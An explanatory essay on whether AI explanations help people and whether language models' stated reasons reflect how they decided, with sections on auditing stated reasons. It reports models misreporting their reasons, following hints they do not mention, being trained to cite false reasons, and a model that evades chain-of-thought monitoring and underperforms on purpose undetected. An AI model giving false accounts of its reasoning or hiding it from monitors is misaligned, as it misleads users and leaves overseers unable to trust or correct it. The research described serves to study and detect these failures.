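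In experiments with 1,626 people, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some had help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

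In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting both the words that supported the AI's answer and those that counted against it. People still followed wrong advice more often than they did without explanations, but the effect was weaker. The researchers thought that seeing evidence for both sides encouraged people to consider the alternative.

### What happens when a language model writes the explanation?

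Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. The researchers gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

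The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning text that R1 had produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that text, which may or may not reflect what the model acted on. The last two groups saw an explanation that a different model had written afterward. For one group it argued only for the answer, and for the other it argued both for and against it.

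| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text and the one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative, but their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. By the formula above, they would lower accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 22 per cent of the time. The increase for wrong answers is also small enough that it could easily be chance. On the measure the researchers call "false trust", shown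 in the last column, the group without any explanation did worst. Two-sided arguments look more promising, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but these differences are small too.

When asked whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI, R1, reached its answer, participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts. They found the one-sided arguments the most helpful even though the model that wrote them had played no part in reaching R1's answers.

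Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw only one kind at a time. People usually see only one explanation of a real decision.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations of wrong answers persuasive.

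### When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of task. The first was a set of visual puzzles that required inferring a missing panel from a pattern. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

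The second task used LSAT questions, with 80 people in four groups and an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations written by ChatGPT, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, above the AI's own 60 per cent. The benefit was unusually clear, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

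One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. But the two tasks used explanations from different language models, so the LSAT explanations may have been better. With only 20 people in each group, the result needs repeating.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues that found a similar benefit. Radiologists looking for lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with heat maps. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This seems to conflict with Jabbour's trial, but the heat maps probably had different uses in the two studies. A radiologist can check the highlighted spot for a lesion,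 whereas highlighted bones reveal a bias only to someone who guesses what they mean.

Even specialists do not always benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 per cent when heat maps were added, but the second gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

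Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can improve doctors' decisions even if it does not replicate the system's reasoning. The LSAT and X-ray results support this, since people could use the explanations to check the answers. To reduce overreliance, the researchers suggest that doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. That might well improve diagnoses, but it would not show which criteria the system used.

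Few experiments have tested whether explanations teach people how a system behaves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. An earlier study by Wang and Yin, which Hatherley and colleagues cite, did find that post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. The worker in the company town has to decide whether to move house before he applies for a loan. If the bank's explanation had the same effect on him as GPT-4's had on the participants, he would feel much surer of his choice but would be hardly more likely to choose well.

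## When a language model gives its reasons, are they the ones it acted on?

GPT-4's explanations may have done so little to help people predict its answers because they did not describe how it had chosen them.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates each one from the text so far. If a user asks for a decision and then for the reason, the model calculates the reason from the question and the decision. Sun writes these two steps as

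ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ),

where x is the question, ŷ the answer and z the explanation. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its text from the probabilities on the right. Nothing in this procedure forces z to match the calculation that produced ŷ. If a bank's model turns an applicant down because of his postcode, it may still write that his income was too low, simply because that is what rejection letters usually say.

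A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The order is then

r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r),

where r is the reasoning. This looks safer, because the model calculates the answer partly from the reasoning. But the question x is still there, so the answer may depend on the question alone and ignore the reasoning. The reasoning also comes from a calculation of its own, which it may not describe.

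Suppose the applicant's postcode leads the model to write three sentences about his unstable income, and those sentences lead it to refuse the loan. The sentences did affect the decision, but they hide the postcode's influence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls a text causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. The sentences about income would be causally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

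### Hints that models followed but did not mention

The early evidence came from asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, with a hint added to one copy, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the hints in their stated reasons. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts credit that study with drawing wide attention to the problem. They say its models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed fixed in advance. The models therefore left out the hint and also gave other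 grounds for the answer it favoured.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They found that it did not always do so, and titled their paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies.

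Cheah and colleagues point out that the Anthropic test counts only the cases in which the hint mattered. A high disclosure rate therefore doesn't show that a model's explanations are true. Suppose a hint changes 50 answers out of 200, and the model cites the hint as its reason all 200 times. Its disclosure rate is 100 per cent, even though 150 of its explanations are false.

Sun cites an objection by Zaman and Srivastava (2026) that a chain of thought may leave out an influential hint because the model had little room to write, which would make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. This objection is fair when many factors contributed to an answer, but less convincing when removing the hint alone would have reversed the answer, because even a short list of reasons should include that hint.

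### How Claude added 36 and 59

A clear case of a model describing a method it never used involves simple arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles, on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, since replaced, works internally. They identified internal signals that respond to particular content, such as a number ending in 9, and traced how these signals affected one another and the model's output.

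When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Combining these results gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and afterwards asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced this answer too and found the same signals as before. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to get 95, but the model had not used it.

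The researchers think the mismatch arose because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until the right answers came out, regardless of the method. Neither process rewarded the model for giving explanations that matched its method.

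The same article compares three chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal signals showed that it really did compute the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They could not rule out that it had done one, because their method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

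In the last example, the model again needed the cosine of 23,423, this time to multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the final answer and got 4. The model worked backward from 4, dividing it by 5 to get 0.8. It gave 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. Anyone reading the steps in order would think the cosine had led to the answer.

Two experiments support this account. When the researchers suppressed the signals for the 4, the 5 or the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, by contrast, a different suggestion didn't change the result.

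The researchers chose these few examples with a clear guess about what they would find. The examples show that false accounts occur, but not how often.

### Do self-explanations help predict a model's answers?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how useful the reasons are that 18 language models give for their decisions. They reasoned that if an explanation reveals a model's criteria, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model decides that a patient has heart disease but would have decided otherwise for a younger patient, its explanation should mention age.

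The researchers took cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, employee turnover, and moral dilemmas. They matched each case with another that differed in at most two features, making 7,000 pairs. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first case and the original model's answer, then guessed how the original model would answer the other case. It guessed once without the original model's explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results from five predictors.

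They reported the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

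Every model's explanations helped on average. The gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The average gain differed greatly by subject, at 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas.

A plausible explanation might help even if it came from elsewhere, because it contains general information about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different company or family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, but not by much:

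| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This seems right, since the difference is consistent and too large to be chance. But explanations from a model that had played no part in the decision produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. Different models may use similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation could be largely true of another. Much of the gain may also come from sensible remarks about diabetes or income that reveal little about any particular model.

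An explanation can also improve predictions without naming the right criterion, as the bank's did in the company town. Mayne and colleagues chose real cases over artificial ones, so features that usually occur together in life often did in their test too.

The researchers also classed explanations as highly misleading if they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Rates were about 7 per cent for the leading models and up to 15.1 per cent for the smallest. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have given the same decision both times, so it cannot have determined the model's choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a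 similar explanation and made the same switch.

Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model may not always answer the same question the same way. For two of the models, the researchers estimated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The gain would have been 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for gemma-3-27B-it, compared with about 35 per cent with the models' explanations. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

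When models predicted income, changes in a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. These results don't fit the suspicion that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics, though those from the moral dilemma do. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

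### Are planted hints still a useful test?

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure partly because they think tests with planted hints are becoming less informative. Such a test can examine an explanation only if the hint changes the answer. Suppose a hint changes 300 answers out of 1,000 for an old model but only 5 for a new one. The new model's rate of disclosure would then depend on five cases, and if the hint changed no answers, there would be no rate to report. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

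The argument is sound, but the signal had not disappeared everywhere by early 2026. Hase and Potts used hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. One set of hints changed 35 per cent of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, gave to general knowledge questions, and another set changed 16 per cent. There were still plenty of cases to examine, at least for this model.

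A model could also achieve a low failure rate on such tests by ignoring an irrelevant criterion, such as a professor's opinion, without describing the criteria it does use any more accurately. GPT-5.2's principle of inaction, for example, misled the predictors without any planted hint.

Mayne and colleagues' measure also has limits. It covers only choices between two answers, not yet free text. Because it is an average, it is weak evidence about any single explanation. The models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not hold when models have one. Newer versions have since replaced the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models in the study.

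### Models trained to give true or false reasons

Mayne and colleagues could not compare the explanations with the models' real criteria, because nobody knew what those were. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the criteria themselves. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each version learned its own randomly generated rule, which used one to four of the ten input fields.

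In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether anyone was keeping logs, and how risky the request was. A third of the models learned only to decide. Another third also learned to give true reasons, such as low oversight. The rest also learned to give false reasons, such as the user's trust score, and these never mentioned a field from the real rule. All the models the researchers kept applied their real rules correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

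An observer, also a language model (GPT-5.1), was then given ten inputs with the decisions on them and tried to work out the rule. Some observers received only these, some also received the deciding model's stated reasons, and others received the results of an interpretability method, which analyses a model's internal calculations. To obtain the stated reasons, the researchers gave the deciding model its own decision followed by the word "because" and let it continue for ten tokens. Another model applied each proposed rule to 90 further inputs.

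The table shows the share of decisions that observers predicted correctly and a score for how well they identified the fields in the rule. The score is 100 if an observer names all the right fields and no wrong ones.

| Extra information | Measure | Models giving no reasons | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decisions predicted | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
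| None | Field score | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Stated reasons | Decisions predicted | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Stated reasons | Field score | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Best interpretability method | Decisions predicted | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Best interpretability method | Field score | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |

When the reasons were true, reading them was the best way to find the rule, and no interpretability method improved on it. False reasons lowered the field score by 8 points compared with having no reasons, but they lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. The observers could check the reasons against ten real decisions, some of which presumably contradicted the false reasons.

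The best interpretability method, relevance patching, estimates how strongly each field pushes the model's output toward yes or no. It worked about equally well whether the model's reasons were true, false or absent. A simpler method of the same type also helped, but less. Several other methods, including one that traces internal signals much as Anthropic did in the addition study, did not reliably improve on the ten decisions alone. The contrast with the addition study may be partly due to the choice of examples, since the Anthropic researchers already suspected what they would find, while the observers in *Pando* had to discover an unknown rule.

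Zhong and colleagues examined why most of the methods failed. Relevance patching scores depended mainly on whether the rule used a field, while scores from several other methods depended more on which field it was. Those methods detected information the model held, whether or not it used it, so the model's trust score field might get a high number just because the model had registered it.

Even the best method had trouble with complicated rules. When a rule used four fields and the model gave no reasons, observers with relevance patching correctly predicted 60.8 per cent of decisions, compared with about half for guessing. They did better at identifying the fields, scoring 56.7 compared with 34.0 for observers without the method. They could often tell which fields the model had considered, but not how those fields determined its decision.

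The models in *Pando* were deliberately trained to give false reasons, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary models give them. They do show that a model can learn to apply one rule reliably while consistently citing another. The models were also very small by current standards, and each input listed its fields by name. Real cases will often be harder, because nobody can list in advance everything a large model might have considered.

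### Can training make models report their real reasons?

Ordinary training doesn't reward models for describing their own decisions correctly, and two studies from 2026 tried adding such a reward. Hase and Potts gave a model a question with a hint and had it write a chain of thought and an answer. A second model read these and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state whether the hint had influenced its answer. The researchers then trained it on the successful versions. They wanted the model to disclose the influence of hints, and did not try to stop it from following them.

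They measured success with the formula

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A reader who catches 64 per cent of the influenced answers and never raises a false alarm scores √(0.64 × 1), or 80 per cent. A reader who blames the hint every time scores 0. Training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by 35 percentage points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Training worked better than describing the test to the model or telling it to reason for longer.

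The accuracy of the second model's predictions improved much less, by only 2 percentage points, on general questions without hints, such as the same question about a different substance. The training helped with new kinds of hint, but not with hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. This suggests that the model learned something narrower than how to report its reasons.

Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned a factor that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. In one example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. If the question says he "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that he wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. They inserted words like this into thousands of questions and calculated the correlation between whether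 a word had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 1 would mean the model mentioned a word exactly when it had changed the answer.

The models were first trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular word had changed their decision. For Llama3.1-8B, this raised the correlation between its replies and the truth from about zero to 0.537. But when the same models had to explain their decisions, they often failed to mention words that they could identify as influential. Rewarding them directly for disclosing these words worked better, and raised the correlation between a word's influence and whether the model mentioned it to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B.

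These correlations are far from perfect, and their meaning is uncertain. Cheah and colleagues determined which words mattered by testing each model before training, and did not update the results as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have shifted to fit the old results. In that case, part of the improvement would come from the model's decisions changing to match its explanations, rather than from its explanations becoming more accurate. They also tested only two small models. Training on inserted words carried over weakly to hints about a user's opinion in Llama3.1-8B and did not clearly carry over in Qwen3-8B.

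Both studies relied on factors that the researchers had planted and could therefore check. A lender that wanted its model to report its reasons for refusing loans would need to know which of the applicant's details had mattered in each training case. Most of those details would not be single words that someone had inserted.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers want chains of thought to be informative because they use them to watch for misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can tell when it is doing something wrong. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. A chain of thought that reveals sabotage is useful to a monitor even if it misdescribes how the model did its arithmetic, and a model can give entirely false reasons for a harmless decision. But a model that leaves incriminating information out of its reasoning gives an unfaithful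 account of what it did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without being detected. The model's system card, a longer technical report, calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

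OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol did. A model may misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does, so this does not contradict the findings. The tests do not measure how often Astra misstates its reasons when a user asks an ordinary question, so they do not show whether its explanations are more or less faithful than those of older models.

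A post on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, makes a related objection to Anthropic's monitoring of a model it has since replaced. The post argues that reading a chain of thought cannot reveal reasoning that never appears in the text. In the addition study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 95 without writing down any steps.

OpenAI concludes that auditors will need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. The best such method in *Pando* improved observers' predictions by about 4 percentage points when the model gave false reasons. The models were small and followed rules that used at most four fields.

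## How can a stated reason be tested?

In *Pando*, the researchers chose the rules themselves, so they could mark every stated reason right or wrong. Nobody outside a bank or an insurer knows its rules that well. It is still possible to catch a false reason, and the methods differ mainly in what they require: a document, the chance to run the system again, data on what happened to people later, or access to the model itself. Documents are the place to start, because a single page can sometimes settle the question.

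### What the records can show

A build record is the set of documents that show how a developer made a system and how an organisation uses it. The most useful entries are the quantity the developer trained the model to predict, the list of features, the threshold, and any targets that managers set for the staff who act on the scores. If a vendor claims that a score measures illness but the training record lists next year's spending as the target, the claim is false, and no experiment is needed to show it. If a letter cites diabetes as a reason but the feature list contains no diagnoses, the letter is also false. Records of staff targets, such as the target alleged at naviHealth, would show a pressure on decisions that no analysis of the software could detect.

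Auditors with black-box access can only enter inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the model's internal numbers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which includes code, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that without the training data, objective and method, researchers can only guess why an algorithm produces a disparity.

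Records can refute a claim more easily than they can confirm it. A feature on the list may have had no influence, and the documents may describe an older version of the model or repeat a misunderstanding, like that of the imaginary team leader who said his tool predicted risk. The code that selects the training target is therefore better evidence of what the target was than a written description.

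A record of one user's activity is sometimes enough to test a stated reason. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) compared the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending videos with the behaviour of automated accounts they had created. One account that had never posted a comment got the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of its recommended videos. The researchers could tell that this reason was false without knowing how the recommendation system works, but they could not tell where the error arose. If TikTok's records wrongly contained comments by that account, the explanation might have correctly described how the system chose the videos and been wrong only about the user.

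### Turning a reason into a prediction

When the records don't settle the matter, the next step is to work out what the stated reason implies about other decisions. For example, "We turned you down because your credit history is too short" implies that the same person with a longer history would have done better. "You do not meet our lending criteria" has no such implication, so no test could show it to be wrong.

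Even the specific reason has a strong reading, that a longer history would have changed the decision, and a weak one, that it would only have raised the score. A tester should ask the lender which one it means before running any test. Otherwise a lender whose explanation fails under the strong reading can claim to have meant the weak one. An outsider who sees only approvals and refusals can test only the strong reading, because a change in the score doesn't show unless it crosses the threshold.

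A claim about a system's objective can be tested by checking what it implies. If a hospital's software ranks patients by illness, two equally ill patients should get about the same rank even if one has much higher bills. Similarly, if a patient missed a place on a programme for clinical reasons, she should have missed it even if places had been free.

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a lender turns down 200 people and tells each that the main reason was a short credit history. An auditor who can run the lender's model reruns every application with a ten-year history and everything else unchanged. The model approves 12. She then restores the original histories and lowers each applicant's credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use. This time the model approves 140, none of whom were among the 12.

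The 12 alone would be hard to interpret, since these applicants might have had so many problems that no single correction could help. The 140 rule this out for most of them. These people would have got their loans, even with short histories, if they had been using less of their credit, and a longer history would not have helped them. The letters gave them the wrong reason and bad advice, because someone who believes the letter will wait for her history to lengthen instead of paying down a credit card.

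Neither correction alone helped the remaining 48 people, but the faults may still have contributed to their refusals. If either fault is enough for a refusal, the model will still refuse when only one is corrected. The auditor therefore corrects both together, and the model approves 40 of the 48.

| Application the model approves | Applicants | What accounts for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| With a longer history | 12 | The short history |
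| With lower utilisation | 140 | The high utilisation |
| Only with both changes | 40 | Either fault was enough |
| None of these | 8 | Something else was enough |

In the 40 cases, the letter cites a criterion that would have led to refusal on its own, so the letter is incomplete but not false. An auditor who tested only single changes would have counted just 12 reasons as correct, or 6 per cent. Including the 40 gives a fairer figure of 52, or 26 per cent.

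The error can be much worse when applicants fail two criteria at once. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with less than two years of credit history and anyone using more than 80 per cent of their credit. If all 200 applicants have both faults, correcting one fault alone will not reverse any refusal. An auditor who corrects only one fault at a time will report that history had no effect, although every letter was true.

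Testing pairs of changes no longer works if a third fault is also enough for refusal. Ten features can be changed in 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no changes. Some US car lenders use models with more than a thousand features, according to *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) from the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs. Starting with an application the model approves and adding one fault at a time takes fewer tests. With the strict lender, a short history alone would turn approval into refusal, which would show that the letters were right. Shapley values would attribute half of the refusal to each of the two faults.

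In a related criticism, Mayne and colleagues argue that testing language models by varying one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors work together.

### Applicants who could not exist

The auditor gave everyone a ten-year credit history, including applicants aged 21, who would have had to start borrowing at 11. The model has learned nothing about such people, or about the imaginary patient with forty hospital visits and no bills, so its output for them is unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues note that unrealistic inputs can distort evaluations of explanations. Editing text causes the same problem. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to records of breast cancer patients, it produced descriptions that were medically inconsistent.

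The auditor's changes may also contradict the rest of the file. Suppose the model receives both the length of the credit history and the age of the oldest account, and she changes the history to ten years but leaves the oldest account at eight months. If the model relies on the account's age, her change does nothing, and she wrongly concludes that a longer history wouldn't have helped. The lender could then fairly object that some of the 140 might have been approved with a longer history.

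She could change both fields together. That would show that the history matters in some form but not which field the model uses, which is enough to check a letter that says only "short credit history". She could also look for pairs of real applicants who differ in little besides their history. Such pairs exist, but the two applicants will usually differ in other ways too, and one of those differences may explain the result.

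If changing only one field changes the model's output, the model responds to that field at least sometimes, even if the altered input could never occur in practice. To show that the field affected any real applicant, the auditor needs a realistic case.

### Repeated tests on language models and live platforms

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so running it once before and once after a change to the prompt proves little. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They built an automated procedure in which one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause.

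In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 give values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

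That comparison alone doesn't show why the names mattered, since any new names might have helped. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it, which supports the conclusion that names suggesting a range misled Gemma. Further edits like these are worth making even when the first result is dramatic.

Karvonen and colleagues also discarded some edits. Some changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change had worked. Others affected behaviour that was unstable anyway, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the frequency moved by 15 or less. They treated only the measured effects of the edits as evidence, because many of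 the investigator's written explanations were likely to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

Auditors of social media cannot edit a user's file and run the system again, so they create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of this kind. In each test, both accounts scrolled through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart. One pair behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. In other pairs, the accounts differed in location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed their creators.

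Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations, whereas an audit three and a half years earlier had found that following did. TikTok may have changed its system in between, or the system may not have taken likes and follows into account in some of the tests. The researchers found signs of the latter in the data TikTok held on their accounts, which they requested under European privacy law. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users. A test may therefore find no effect because the change never reached the system. The lender's auditor would have the same problem if she typed a longer credit history into an application form while the lender's software took the real one from a credit bureau.

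Mosnar and colleagues also found that measuring the same feeds in a different way could lead to completely different findings. The replication took about nine person-months. Automation may reduce the work such audits require. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts run by AI agents that consider each item before acting on it. An auditor can set the agents' behaviour separately from the characteristics of the users they represent, making two accounts with different characteristics behave alike to see whether the platform still treats them differently.

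### Does an explanation help people predict new decisions?

A single-change test checks one implication of a stated reason. A broader test checks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the system will do in new cases. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a person who sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental picture of how the model works. She then tries to infer the model's output for each new input from that picture, which isn't always possible.

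The same paper proposes judging explanations on generality and precision. A general explanation is informative about many inputs besides the original one, and a precise one leads to predictions that match what the model does. An explanation can have one quality without the other. "We refuse everyone with a history shorter than ten years" covers many applicants but may be wrong about most of them. "We refused you because your history is exactly 13 months long" might be right about everyone it covers, but it covers very few people.

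To isolate what the explanation contributes, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made with and without it, as Mayne and colleagues did.

The lender's letters would do very badly on this test. Someone who believes them will predict that all 200 applicants would be approved if they had a ten-year history, and she will be right for only 12 of them. Tossing a coin for each applicant would give about 100 correct predictions.

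An accurate explanation can still produce a poor result. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that correctly explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The predictor must then guess how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She can understand the explanation perfectly and still guess wrong because she doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A good result doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate, as the bank's explanation in the company town illustrates.

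The result also depends on who makes the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, often through confident, specific claims that were wrong. An auditor who used only a weak predictor would have approved these explanations.

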